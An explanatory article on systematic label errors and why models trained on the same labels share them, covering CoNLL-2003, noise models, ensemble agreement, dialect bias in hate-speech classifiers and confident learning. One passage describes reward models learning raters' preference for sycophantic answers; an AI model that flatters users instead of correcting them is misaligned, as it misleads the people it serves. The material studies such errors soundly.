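# Systematic label errors that every model trained on the same labels reproduces

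## Label errors and the use of agreement between models

Machine-learning models learn from labelled examples, and when the wrong labels follow a pattern, a model can learn that pattern too. A well-studied case involves football clubs in CoNLL-2003, a corpus of Reuters news articles in which annotators marked each name as a person, a place, an organisation or "miscellaneous". Researchers have used it for some two decades to train and test programs for named entity recognition, the task of finding and classifying names in text. Football clubs are organisations, but many are named after cities, and the annotators often marked those as places. In *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models*, Jain, Wallace and colleagues (2022) traced a model's predictions back to the training examples behind them and reported that the mislabelled clubs led to similar mistakes on new text, giving Manchester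 United as an example.

The annotators marked teams as places most regularly in American fixture lists, which announce games in the form ANAHEIM AT BUFFALO. They labelled the second team, the home team, as a place. Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024), in *CoNLL#*, note 41 such cases and find the same choice in the training, development and test portions of the corpus. Rücker and Akbik (2023), in *CleanCoNLL*, call the ambiguity understandable, since the first team plays both against the second and at its home ground. Whether a label is wrong also depends on the annotators' instructions. Under the written guidelines, a local club called by its city's name is an organisation, while a national side called by its country's name is a place. Marking "Buffalo" as a place is therefore an error, but marking "Japan" as a place in a report on the Asian Cup is not.

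A *label* is the answer attached to a training example. Here it is a type of name, but in other tasks it may be a diagnosis or a choice between two responses. The *supervisor* is whoever or whatever produces the labels, and may be one person, a group of paid raters or another model. A *student* is a model that learns from a supervisor's labels. An *ensemble* is a set of students whose answers to the same input are compared or combined. A *shared error* is a wrong answer that every member of the ensemble gives to the same input.

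### Errors with and without a pattern

Other wrong labels in the same corpus have no such explanation. *Identifying Incorrect Labels in the CoNLL-2003 Corpus* (Reiss, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes an article in which the annotators marked the word "Wednesday" as an organisation, presumably because somebody's attention slipped. This is a *random label error*, a wrong label that nothing in the input predicts. A *systematic label error* recurs on inputs with a recognisable feature, so a student can learn to predict it. For example, a postal clerk who believes that Paris, Texas, is in France will misdirect every letter addressed there, and an apprentice who learns by watching the clerk will do the same.

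Systematic errors in real datasets are usually less consistent than the clerk's. *Annotation Error Detection* (2022) reports that the CoNLL annotators marked some sports teams as places and others as organisations, so the error is a tendency rather than a rule. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (Brodley and Friedl, 1999) lists subjective judgement, data-entry mistakes and insufficient information as causes of label errors. Information is insufficient when, for example, doctors cannot perform the test that would confirm a diagnosis. Data-entry mistakes tend to be random, but missing information can easily produce a pattern, because the patients who go without the test may well have something in common.

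The technical literature also sorts label errors by what their probability depends on. Let *x* be the input, *y* its true class and *ỹ* the label that the supervisor recorded. In the simplest model, *symmetric noise*, every label has the same fixed probability of flipping. Under *class-conditional noise*, the probability depends only on the true class, so P(*ỹ* | *y*) describes it completely. Suppose an annotator sorts animal photographs by pressing buttons, and hits "rabbit" instead of the neighboring "hare" button one time in twenty. Every hare then has the same chance of being mislabeled. Under *instance-dependent noise*, which *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) writes as P(*ỹ* | *x*, *y*), the probability varies between examples of the same class. A husky photographed in snow is more likely to be labeled "wolf" than a husky on a sofa. The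 standard professional example is medical imaging, where poor or difficult scans are more likely to be misread.

This division differs from the one between random and systematic errors, because class-conditional errors can be either. The misplaced finger causes errors that are close to random, since nothing in a photograph of one hare makes it more likely to be mislabelled than another. An annotator who takes all hares for rabbits also makes class-conditional errors, but these are entirely systematic. The mislabelled football clubs are instance-dependent errors, because a club with a city's name is much more likely to be mislabelled than a bank, though both are organisations.

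The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) observed that most existing methods assumed that label noise does not depend on the particular input, because noise that does is hard to model. *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) argued from a statistical test that the noise in real datasets is unlikely to be class-conditional, meaning dependent only on the true class. More recent theory allows noise to depend on the input, usually within limits. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) covers two-class problems and requires that, for every input, the probability of mislabelling a true positive and the probability of mislabelling a true negative add up to less than one. This keeps the recorded label informative about the true one. An error that the supervisor makes every time on some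 kind of input breaks the condition, because one of the two probabilities is then one.

### Why people compare models

A model's errors can be found by checking its answers against a set known to be right, but such a set is often missing. Researchers usually substitute a test set, a part of the labelled data held back from training, whose labels contain the same systematic errors. Brodley and Friedl warned that when one mechanism has labelled all the data, high accuracy on the test set may only mean that the model has fitted those errors well. On the fixture lists, for example, a program that correctly answers "organisation" for Buffalo is marked wrong, while one that answers "place" is marked right.

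Wrong labels can also lower a model's score, because the test counts some correct predictions as errors. Rücker and Akbik had two experts examine 100 supposed mistakes by a model trained on the original corpus, and the experts judged 47% of them to be correct. This kind of review covers only cases where the model and the label differ, so it misses any mistake they share.

Experts have limited time for checking, so people compare the answers of several models to decide what to check. If the models all answer a question differently, most of them must be wrong, and an expert should check the question. If they all give the same answer, people tend to treat it as reliable and leave it unchecked.

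Agreement between models can also be used to find label errors. Reiss and colleagues gathered the outputs of the 16 programs that had competed on the CoNLL corpus in 2003, trained two further ensembles of 17 models each, and looked for names on which the models agreed strongly with one another but not with the corpus. This flagged 3,182 of 35,089 labels, of which 850 proved wrong on inspection. The team noticed early that the method flagged far fewer labels in the portion of the corpus that the models had trained on, because the models' answers matched the existing labels too closely there. They partly solved this by training on nine tenths of the corpus and checking the remaining tenth, ten times over. This stops a model from memorising the label being checked, but the model can still learn an error that the annotators made consistently in all ten parts.

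Agreement between models is useful only if their errors are largely independent, meaning that learning that one model got a question wrong tells you little or nothing about whether the others did. Suppose three models each err independently on 10% of questions. All three err together on 0.1% of questions, and a majority errs on 2.8%, so a majority vote is far more accurate than any single model. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) calls this a "cancellation of errors" and compares it to consulting several medical experts. But if two doctors learned from the same professor to overlook the same disease, the second won't catch it when the first misses it.

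If the three models make exactly the same errors, the vote errs on 10% of the questions, as each model does alone. Brodley and Friedl make this point about their own method, in which several classifiers vote on whether a training label is wrong. If all the classifiers miss the same bad labels, the vote misses as many as a single classifier would. According to the textbook, when errors are correlated, a majority vote can even err more often than its average member, though never more than twice as often.

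The assumption that models make errors independently looks weak for today's language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly had picked the same wrong option. Across 71 models and some 14,000 questions, the average was 60%, compared with the one third expected if models chose at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, it was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but accurate models also shared more errors than inaccurate ones after the analysis controlled for those factors. Choosing the best available models for an ensemble may therefore select for shared errors.

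Newer measurements also show that models share errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In the same study, a vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Comparing the vote with the best model is a little unfair, since a user may not know beforehand which model is best, so the 87% agreement is stronger evidence of shared errors.

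These studies show that models make the same errors, but not that shared labels cause them. The errors could also coincide because language models share much of their training text, or because some questions contain a tempting wrong option. A mistake in the official answer key would also inflate the figures, because every model that answered correctly would be counted as making the same error. Measuring the effect of shared labels requires studying student models whose supervisor is known.

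### Labels that record a preference

The labels for training today's popular assistants are often judgements of quality. Developers start with a language model trained to continue text. They have it write two or more responses to the same request, and a rater records which is better in a *preference label*. The developers use many of these labels to train a *reward model* (some papers call it a preference model), which takes a request and a response and returns a score. Training adjusts the reward model so that responses raters preferred score higher than those they rejected. The assistant then produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of response more probable. A simpler way to use the scores is *best-of-N*, which samples N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. Either way, raters see only a small fraction of what the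 assistant writes, and the reward model takes their place for the rest. If raters tend to prefer *sycophantic* answers, which agree with or flatter the user when they should correct or qualify what the user said, the preference labels contain a systematic error. The reward model can learn this error, just as the name-finding program learned to mistake clubs for places.

The supervisor may also be a model that is less capable than the student. Researchers call this *weak-to-strong training* and study it partly as a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise systems that know more than they do. They measure its success by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR). If the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, a strong model trained on true labels 80%, and the strong student trained on the weak labels 70%, the student has recovered half the gap. PGR measures how much the student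 improves on its supervisor, but doesn't show which of the supervisor's mistakes the student repeats.

In each of these settings, a team can train many models with different architectures and random starting points and compare their answers, but all the models learn from the same labels. Ten models may agree that Buffalo is a place because the sentence supports that reading, or because annotators in the 2000s habitually labelled such names as places in fixture lists. The answers alone can't distinguish these two cases, so agreement between the models doesn't by itself show that the label is correct.

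## Why training averages out random label errors and learns systematic ones

A student is trained on inputs and the labels a supervisor gave them, without access to the true labels. Training adjusts the student until its outputs fit the supervisor's labels as closely as possible. Whether the student reproduces the supervisor's mistakes depends mainly on which label is most common for each kind of input, as a short calculation shows.

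### What a student learns from wrong labels

This example has two classes, 0 and 1. As before, *x* is the input, *y* is its true class and *ỹ* is its recorded label. The student outputs *q*, the probability it assigns to label 1. Most classifiers learn by minimising the *log loss*, which is −log *q* when the recorded label is 1 and −log(1 − *q*) when it is 0. The loss is small when the student assigns the recorded label a high probability and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

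Suppose a share *p̃* of the labels on inputs like *x* are 1. The student's average loss on these inputs is

L(*q*) = −*p̃* log *q* − (1 − *p̃*) log(1 − *q*).

The slope of this curve, −*p̃*/*q* + (1 − *p̃*)/(1 − *q*), is zero only at *q* = *p̃*. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so this is its lowest point. A flexible student with enough data therefore outputs P(*ỹ* = 1 | *x*), the probability of the recorded label, and the calculation does not involve the true class *y*.

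Suppose annotators marked 90% of the home teams in the fixture lists as places, although all of them are organisations. A student that gives "place" a probability of 90% has an average loss of 0.33. A student that gives "place" only 10% is closer to the truth, but its average loss is 2.08, more than six times as much. Training will move the second student's answers towards the annotators' mistake.

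How far the recorded labels lead away from the truth depends on how often the supervisor flips them. Let *p* be the true probability of class 1 for an input, *ρ*₁ the probability that the supervisor records a true 1 as 0, and *ρ*₀ the probability that the supervisor records a true 0 as 1. All three may vary with the input. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, start from the formula

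*p̃* = (1 − *ρ*₁)*p* + *ρ*₀(1 − *p*).

If the supervisor flips both classes at the same rate *f*, the formula becomes

*p̃* − ½ = (1 − 2*f*)(*p* − ½).

When *f* is below one half, the factor (1 − 2*f*) is positive, so errors pull the student's output towards 50% but the right class is still the more probable one. At exactly one half the labels carry no information, and above one half the wrong class becomes more probable. Menon and colleagues prove that the best possible classifier stays the same as long as *f* is below one half at every input, even if *f* varies greatly between inputs. Errors that depend on the input can therefore still average out, except on inputs where most of the labels are wrong.

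Their proof covers only the choice of the more probable class, and random label errors still change the probabilities themselves. Suppose a clinic orders a biopsy whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 10%, and 20% of its training labels are wrong at random. For a patient who certainly has no cancer, the student outputs 20%, so the clinic would order a biopsy for everybody. It could correct for this by raising its threshold to 26%, but it would need to know the error rate to calculate that figure.

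Supervisors also often err in one direction more than the other. Suppose a moderator marks 60% of harmless jokes as abuse and misses 10% of real abuse. The labels are still informative, because real abuse is labeled "abuse" 90% of the time and jokes only 60%. But "abuse" is the more common label for both, so a student trained on these labels that picks the more probable one will call the jokes abuse every time, rather than 60% of the time as the moderator did.

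### How errors that are rare overall can dominate locally

With more than two classes, random errors do even less harm, because they spread over all the wrong classes while the true label only has to be the most common one. If 80% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong at random, the true label still has a share of 20%, while each of the nine wrong ones has about 9%. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) show in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* that with *c* classes the best classifier withstands such random errors until (*c* − 1)/*c* of the labels are wrong, which is 90% for ten classes and 99.9% for a thousand. If the errors in each class all go to one particular wrong class, as when an annotator labels hares as rabbits, the limit drops to 50%.

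They tested this on artificial data, using points on a plane from up to ten classes, with 100 training examples per class. A small neural network learned the true classes well until the share of random errors came close to the predicted limit, and then its accuracy collapsed. The result was different when the errors depended on where a point lay. In the worst arrangement, they flipped the labels of points far from any class boundary, which are the clearest examples of their class. Accuracy then fell significantly with only 10% or 20% of all labels wrong.

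A low overall error rate gives little protection against systematic errors because they can be concentrated in one region of the inputs. If 10% of the labels are wrong and all of them fall on the same tenth of the inputs, every label in that tenth is wrong. The usual assumption, which Menon and colleagues consider reasonable, is that annotators make more mistakes on harder inputs, near the boundary between classes. Because the right answer there is uncertain anyway, those mistakes do less damage than errors on inputs that are easy for somebody who knows the subject but that the supervisor habitually misreads.

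Training on more labels makes a model less likely to learn random errors but more likely to learn systematic ones. If 30% of the labels on some kind of input are wrong, the wrong labels are in the majority in about 8% of samples of 11 labels, and in fewer than one in 10,000 samples of 101. If 70% are wrong, the right labels are in the majority equally rarely. A few models trained on 11 such labels each may therefore learn the right label by chance and disagree with the rest, but with 101 labels each, practically all of them will learn the same error.

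This calculation assumes that each student learns from its own sample. If students learn from the same 11 labels and most of those happen to be wrong, they all learn the same error. Random errors can therefore also cause shared errors where labels are scarce.

### Five students and two sets of labels

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose two sets of labels for a two-class task are each 90% correct. In the *scattered* set, the errors are random. In the *patterned* set, every label is wrong for a recognisable tenth of the inputs, say all photographs taken at night. Five models are then trained on each set. Each model learns the most common label for each kind of input, but departs from it on 4% of inputs, independently of the other models.

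Students trained on the scattered set have learned the correct labels, so all five are wrong together only if they all depart from what they learned on the same input. The probability of this is 0.04⁵, or about one in ten million. Students trained on the patterned set have learned the correct labels for daytime photographs and the wrong labels for night-time ones. All five follow what they learned on 0.96⁵, or about 81.5%, of inputs, and this rate is the same for daytime and night-time photographs. One in ten of their unanimous answers is therefore a wrong answer about a night-time photograph.

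| | Scattered errors | Patterned errors |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are correct | 90% | 90% |
| One student's accuracy, judged by the truth | 96% | 86.8% |
| One student's accuracy, judged by held-out labels | 86.8% | 96% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote, judged by the truth | 99.9% | 90.0% |
| Inputs on which all five students agree | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| Unanimous answers that are wrong | about 1 in 8 million | 10% |

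Someone who knows that 10% of the labels are wrong would put the chance of an error in a randomly chosen label at 10%. They should still put it at 10% after learning that all five students trained on the patterned set agree, because that agreement carries no information about this error. Adding more students doesn't help, because it only brings the vote closer to the pattern in the labels.

The held-out labels contain the same errors, which makes the problem worse, as Brodley and Friedl warned. Students trained on the patterned set score 96% on these labels, while students trained on the scattered set score only 86.8%, so a team that chose between the two groups by test score would choose the wrong one.

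The example assumes that the students depart from the pattern equally often by day and by night. If the error were harder to learn, and they departed from it on 20% of night-time photographs, all five would agree on only 33% of those photographs. The share of unanimous answers that were wrong would then fall from 10% to about 4%. The students' disagreements would reveal part of the error, so a team that checked the disputed photographs would have a good chance of discovering what was wrong. An ensemble therefore reveals more of an error when its members have learned it less completely.

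### Which errors a student can learn

A student can learn an error only if it can predict the error from the input. If an annotator works carelessly on Friday afternoons and the data don't include the time, the resulting errors are effectively random for the student. Supervisors often work from different information than their students. Brodley and Friedl give the example of an analyst who labels pixels by looking at a satellite or other image, while the program receives only each pixel's numerical values. Errors caused by something only the analyst can see will average out unless one of those values varies with it.

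A student's input may also contain only part of the relevant feature. For example, a program that classifies names one word at a time, without the surrounding sentence, can't recognise a fixture list, so it learns whichever label is most common for "Buffalo" across the whole corpus. It avoids the annotators' error if most mentions are labelled correctly, but if most mentions come from fixture lists, it repeats the error in every other text in which the team appears.

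The error must also be common enough for a student to learn it. If a million articles include only one mislabelled fixture list, the student is unlikely to learn a separate rule for fixture lists. Developers often keep models from learning rules based on very few examples, because such rules tend to reflect accidents. But rare exceptions can be real, and Brodley and Friedl cite earlier work noting that they are hard to tell apart from errors, especially when the errors are systematic. A student that ignores every rare pattern will avoid some label errors, but if it has learned that birds fly, it will also be wrong about penguins.

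Whether a student learns a systematic error also depends on what it knew before training. This prior knowledge can be pictured as a number of imaginary labels that the student has already seen. Suppose a student starts as if it had seen 20 correct labels for one kind of input, and then receives only wrong ones. It gives the error a probability of 20% after five wrong labels, 50% after 20, and about 91% after 200. Neural networks don't keep such a count, but the example shows why a well-informed student may resist a small set of bad labels and still be misled by a large one. Experiments on weak-to-strong training test this resistance by changing the pattern of the errors while keeping the share of wrong labels fixed. Prior knowledge can also favour the error, if a language model's pretraining text contains the same prejudice as the labels.

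### What changes when students differ

Teams that build an ensemble usually vary the random seed, the order of the data or the architecture. The seed sets a network's starting weights, and the order determines which examples adjust those weights first. Both affect which solution a student reaches when several fit the data. They produce the scatter around the learned pattern, which is the independent 4% in the example above. They don't affect *p̃*, the share of each label on a given kind of input, which all the students are trained to match. Averaging many such students therefore removes their individual errors but not the errors they all learned from the supervisor.

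Giving each student a different random portion of the data has much the same effect, because *p̃* is about the same in every large portion. *Boosting* makes the models differ more deliberately, by training them in sequence and giving more weight to the examples that earlier models got wrong. But Brodley and Friedl point out that these models may still fit systematic errors.

Architecture can matter more, because it affects which features a student can represent. The word-by-word program may label Buffalo correctly while a program that reads whole sentences gets it wrong. This requires one student to be unable to represent the error but able to represent the right answer. Large modern networks can represent most features that a human annotator would notice, so switching between them will often change only the scatter. Changing the supervisor changes *p̃*, but this helps only if the new supervisor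 doesn't make the same systematic error.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, check a model on new, unlabelled data by training further models and looking for inputs on which they disagree with it. They acknowledge that this method misses errors when the checking models make similar mistakes, so these models must be either correct or diverse on the inputs that the original model gets wrong. They measure diversity as the probability that two of the checking models disagree on such an input. For the five students of the patterned set, this probability is 7.7% on night-time photographs, the same as on daytime ones.

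The method did well in tests on 59 tasks, but it is meant to find errors on data that differ from the training data. A photograph may show an object that none of the models has seen, and models that have to guess will often guess differently. With a systematic label error, the models have seen many examples of the object, all with the same wrong name.

### Patterns before isolated errors

The calculation with log loss describes a student that can't treat each training example separately, but large neural networks can memorise individual labels, including random errors, if training goes on long enough. Such a network would label "Wednesday" as "organisation" in the one article where an annotator did so.

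Networks nevertheless tend to learn common patterns before they memorise isolated errors, and the log loss helps to explain why. Let *z* be the score that the network converts into the probability *q*. For each example, the slope of the loss with respect to *z* is *q* − *ỹ*, and training moves the score in the opposite direction. At the start *q* is about one half, so every slope has about the same magnitude. If 900 similar examples have one label and 100 have the other, their combined effect is to move the scores towards the majority label. Once the network fits the 900, their slopes shrink towards zero, while the slopes for the 100 grow in magnitude. The network can fit the 100 only by finding something that distinguishes each of them from its neighbours, which takes longer.

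A network learns common patterns before it memorises individual exceptions, so developers can reduce the effect of random label errors by stopping training early or by treating examples with a persistently high loss as suspect. But a systematic error is also a common pattern, so the network learns it early and the mislabelled examples soon have a low loss. The examples with a high loss are then the few of that kind that an annotator labelled correctly.

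The experiments by Oyen and colleagues fit this account, but the team measured the network after training, so the results don't show the order in which it learned. With random errors below the limit, the network predicted the true classes of new points well and their noisy labels badly, so it had not learned to reproduce the errors. The team also tried recent methods for reducing the effects of label noise, but accuracy still fell when the errors depended on the input. Their data were artificial and their main network was small, so a modern network may fail at quite different error rates.

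### African American English in hate-speech data

The best-documented case concerns African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar that many African Americans use. Social media companies use classifiers to find abusive posts, and researchers train such classifiers on posts that paid workers have labelled. The workers usually see only the text. A worker who doesn't know the dialect may mistake a friendly greeting for an insult, particularly if it contains a word that outsiders use as a slur.

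Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two widely used collections of tweets. In one, at least three workers labelled each of about 25,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither. In the other, five workers labelled each of about 100,000 tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. The team estimated the probability that each tweet was in African American English, using a model that another group had built from 60 million tweets and census data on the places they came from. This probability correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the smaller collection and with "abusive" at 0.35 in the larger one.

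They then trained a neural network on each collection. Among tweets that the workers had not marked offensive, the network trained on the smaller collection called 46.3% of those in AAE offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English typical of white users. A network will make such errors when most similar tweets have the label "offensive". Overall accuracy hid the problem, because the network matched the workers' labels more often on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on the others (87.5%).

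A correlation between dialect and labels doesn't prove that the labels are wrong, since the tweets might have differed in how offensive they were. To test the labelling itself, Sap and colleagues had new workers rate 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with five ratings per tweet in each. Some workers saw only the text, others also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third group were asked to consider the author's likely race. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of how offensive tweets in African American English could be to anyone was 0.55 among workers who saw only the text and 0.44 in each of the other two groups.

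The texts were the same in all three conditions, so the difference must come from what the workers knew or believed about the authors. This is good evidence that missing information affected the original labels, but it doesn't show which ratings were right. Workers who learned about dialect or race may have softened their judgements to avoid appearing prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge, and three quarters of the workers described themselves as white. According to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a further study by Sap and co-authors in 2022 found that people with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic. The errors may therefore come partly from prejudice and partly from unfamiliarity.

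In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a classifier on each of five collections, including the two that Sap and colleagues had used. Their classifiers were much simpler, logistic regressions using only counts of words and short phrases. They ran the classifiers on tweets by people who mostly wrote in AAE and by people who mostly wrote in white-aligned English. In nine of the 11 categories of undesirable tweet across the five collections, the classifiers flagged significantly more tweets by the AAE writers.

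Together, the two studies nearly test whether a different architecture removes the error. The neural network and the word-counting classifier have little in common except their training labels, and both teams applied them to tweets from the same source.

| Training labels and category | Type of student | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection, "offensive" | Neural network | 38.7% | 18.5% |
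| Smaller collection, "offensive" | Word counts | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Larger collection, "abusive" | Neural network | 24.6% | 11.4% |
| Larger collection, "abusive" | Word counts | 17.8% | 8.0% |

The ratio between the dialects is more than two to one in every row. The levels aren't comparable between the two studies, because Sap and colleagues averaged the probabilities that the network gave to each category, while Davidson and colleagues counted the tweets assigned to it. The two teams also selected AAE tweets somewhat differently. Sap and colleagues report that their findings held for the other classifiers they tried in preliminary experiments.

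Using different labellers didn't reliably help either. Feminist and anti-racism activists had labelled one of the five collections, in the hope that they would judge better than untrained workers. The classifier trained on their labels still marked 2.3% of the AAE writers' tweets as sexist, compared with 1.2% of the other writers' tweets.

Label errors are probably not the only cause. The creators of some collections searched Twitter for words from lists of hateful terms, and these searches brought in many AAE tweets. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) notes that a classifier might learn to associate AAE with abuse even if every label were correct. There was also no independent record of which tweets were truly abusive. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and Davidson and colleagues said they could not rule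 out real differences between the two groups of tweets.

To see how much of the gap came from particular words, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same word. Most of the gaps shrank, and some reversed. One of the words was a spelling of the n-word that many African Americans use casually and that was 15 times as common among the AAE writers. Among tweets containing it, the classifier trained on the smaller collection labeled 58% of the AAE writers' tweets as hate speech, compared with 65% of the others, but it still labeled more of the AAE writers' tweets as offensive, 42% compared with 35%. The classifiers had evidently learned a good deal of the bias through individual words. Such an error is easy to learn because even a program that only counts words can represent it.

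### Dialect in tests of language models

Large language models now do some of the labelling that paid workers used to do, and they show a similar bias against African American English (AAE). In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models from nine organisations pairs of short texts with the same content, one in AAE and one in standard American English. All 19 models were more likely to describe the AAE version as angry, by an average of 15 percentage points, and 18 were more likely to describe it as toxic, by an average of 9 points. A team that relied on agreement between these models would have found high agreement despite the bias. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since replaced.

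Törnberg's design removes the main doubt about the Twitter studies, because the two versions of each text differ only in dialect. But it can't show where the bias came from. The models learned from large amounts of text as well as from labels, and they could have learned to associate AAE with anger from either. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) also compared versions of the same text in the two dialects, and the six openly available models it tested gave the two versions different sentiment labels in 15% to 53% of pairs.

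The results for reward models are less uniform. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested how often 17 reward models gave the higher score to the response marked as better in a standard test set. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points when software converted the texts into AAE, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 models. The converted texts may have sounded odd, since AAE speakers had rated one of the conversion tools only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On texts that people had written in both dialects, six models scored the mainstream English version significantly higher, and nine did the same for the AAE version. Those texts lacked the request that reward models normally expect, so neither comparison settles whether reward models favor mainstream English.

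Systems do not all share the error to the same degree. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 posts containing slurs that members of the targeted groups sometimes use among themselves. People from those groups had judged whether each use was friendly or hostile. For posts with the n-word, nearly all the systems agreed with these judgments less often than chance would predict, and the best did barely better than chance. But the systems differed widely overall. WildGuard, a moderation model meant for conversations with chatbots, flagged every friendly post as harmful, while others recognised many of them as friendly. Adding definitions of friendly and hostile use to the instructions improved the results of GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but worsened those of Llama 3.

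## Confident learning: which label errors it finds and which it misses

Checking every label in a large dataset by hand is usually too expensive, so researchers have built methods that pick out the labels most likely to be wrong. One of the best known is *confident learning*, which compares each label with the prediction of a model trained on other examples from the same dataset. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (*Confident Learning*, 2019) developed the method by combining several older ideas, and released it as a free software package called cleanlab. Because the model learns from labels that come from the same source as the ones it checks, the method misses some systematic errors, though it finds others.

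### How the method works

Confident learning needs the recorded labels and a model's predicted probability of each class for every example. Northcutt and colleagues used four-fold cross-validation to keep the model from repeating labels it had memorised. In each round, they trained on three quarters of the data and predicted the remaining quarter, holding out a different quarter each time.

The next step is to set a threshold for each class. Let X*ⱼ* be the set of examples labelled *j*, and p̂*ⱼ*(*x*) the predicted probability that example *x* has that label. The threshold is the average of this probability over the examples that carry the label:

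t*ⱼ* = (1/|X*ⱼ*|) · Σ p̂*ⱼ*(*x*), summed over all *x* in X*ⱼ*.

Models are often more confident about some classes than others, and the thresholds correct for this. Suppose a model gives photographs labelled "wolf" an average wolf probability of 0.8, and photographs labelled "husky" an average husky probability of 0.7. A probability of 0.75 is then above the threshold for husky but below the one for wolf.

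The method then counts examples in a table called the *confident joint*:

C[*i*][*j*] = the number of examples labelled *i* for which p̂*ⱼ*(*x*) ≥ t*ⱼ*.

If an example reaches the thresholds of several classes, the method counts it only towards the most probable of them, and it leaves out examples that reach none. The suspected errors are the examples off the table's diagonal, which have one label but look like another class. For example, if a photograph labelled "wolf" has a husky probability of 0.8 and a wolf probability of 0.2, and the husky threshold is 0.7, the method counts it as a husky and flags it.

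Because the table leaves out the unclear cases, its counts are too small, and the method scales each row up to the number of examples that carry the label. With *n* examples in total, the estimated share that have label *i* and true class *j* is

Q̂[*i*][*j*] = (C[*i*][*j*] / Σ*ₖ* C[*i*][*k*]) · |X*ᵢ*| / *n*.

Suppose 500 photographs are labelled "wolf" and 500 are labelled "husky". Of those labelled "wolf", 360 count as wolves, 40 count as huskies and 100 reach neither threshold. Scaling the 400 counted photographs up to 500 gives 450 wolves and 50 huskies. If 380 of the photographs labelled "husky" count as huskies, 20 count as wolves and 100 reach neither threshold, the same scaling gives 475 huskies and 25 wolves. The method has flagged 60 photographs but estimates that 75 of the 1,000, or 7.5%, have the wrong label.

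Finally, the user removes suspected errors and trains a new model on the rest. The simplest version removes the 60 flagged photographs. Other versions remove the estimated number of errors, starting with the photographs whose recorded label has the lowest probability under the model. The new training run gives more weight to classes that have lost many examples. Here huskies make up an estimated 52.5% of the photographs, but correctly labeled huskies make up only 47.5%, so each of those gets a weight of about 1.1.

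### When the method finds every error

Northcutt and colleagues assume that label noise is class-conditional, meaning that the chance of each wrong label depends only on the true class. Under this assumption, a model that has learned the labels perfectly gives every husky the same probability for each label, equal to the share of huskies that have that label.

They prove that with such ideal probabilities the method finds all the errors and flags no correct labels if each label is more common in its own class than in any other class, and the correct label is the most common one within each class. A second theorem drops the latter condition and allows the predictions to be somewhat wrong. It requires that no example reach two thresholds at once and that no prediction error be large enough to move a probability across a threshold. For example, if a husky's ideal probability is 0.75 and the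 threshold is 0.7, the model's figure may be too low by at most 0.05.

The second theorem means that confident learning can find errors even when most labels in a class are wrong. In an invented example, annotators label 100 photographs of missiles and 100 of other projectiles, such as bullets. They label all the other projectiles correctly but give 60 of the missiles, chosen at random, the label "projectile". A student trained on these labels would label every missile "projectile", because most missiles have that label.

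The student's probabilities contain more information than its answers. It gives each missile a "missile" probability of 0.4, which is low but equals the average among photographs labelled "missile". The threshold for "missile" is therefore 0.4, while the threshold for "projectile" is 0.85. All 60 mislabelled missiles reach the "missile" threshold and none reaches the "projectile" threshold, so the method flags exactly the mislabelled photographs.

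Now suppose that the 60 mislabelled missiles are the ones standing on a launcher, and annotators always label those "projectile". A good model learns this rule, so it gives missiles on launchers a "projectile" probability of 1 and the remaining missiles a "missile" probability of 1. Every photograph then reaches the threshold for its recorded label, and the method finds no errors in the dataset.

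| | Errors at random among missiles | Errors on all missiles on launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles labelled "projectile" | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| "Missile" probability of a mislabelled missile | 0.4 | 0 |
| Threshold for "missile" | 0.4 | 1 |
| Threshold for "projectile" | 0.85 | 1 |
| Errors found | 60 | 0 |
| Estimated share of wrong labels | 30% | 0% |

The annotators confuse the two classes equally often in both cases, so the share of missiles labelled "projectile" is the same. The cases differ in whether the model can predict from the photograph which missiles have the wrong label. Cross-validation and a more accurate model of the labels don't help in the second case, because the model there already predicts every held-out label, including the wrong ones.

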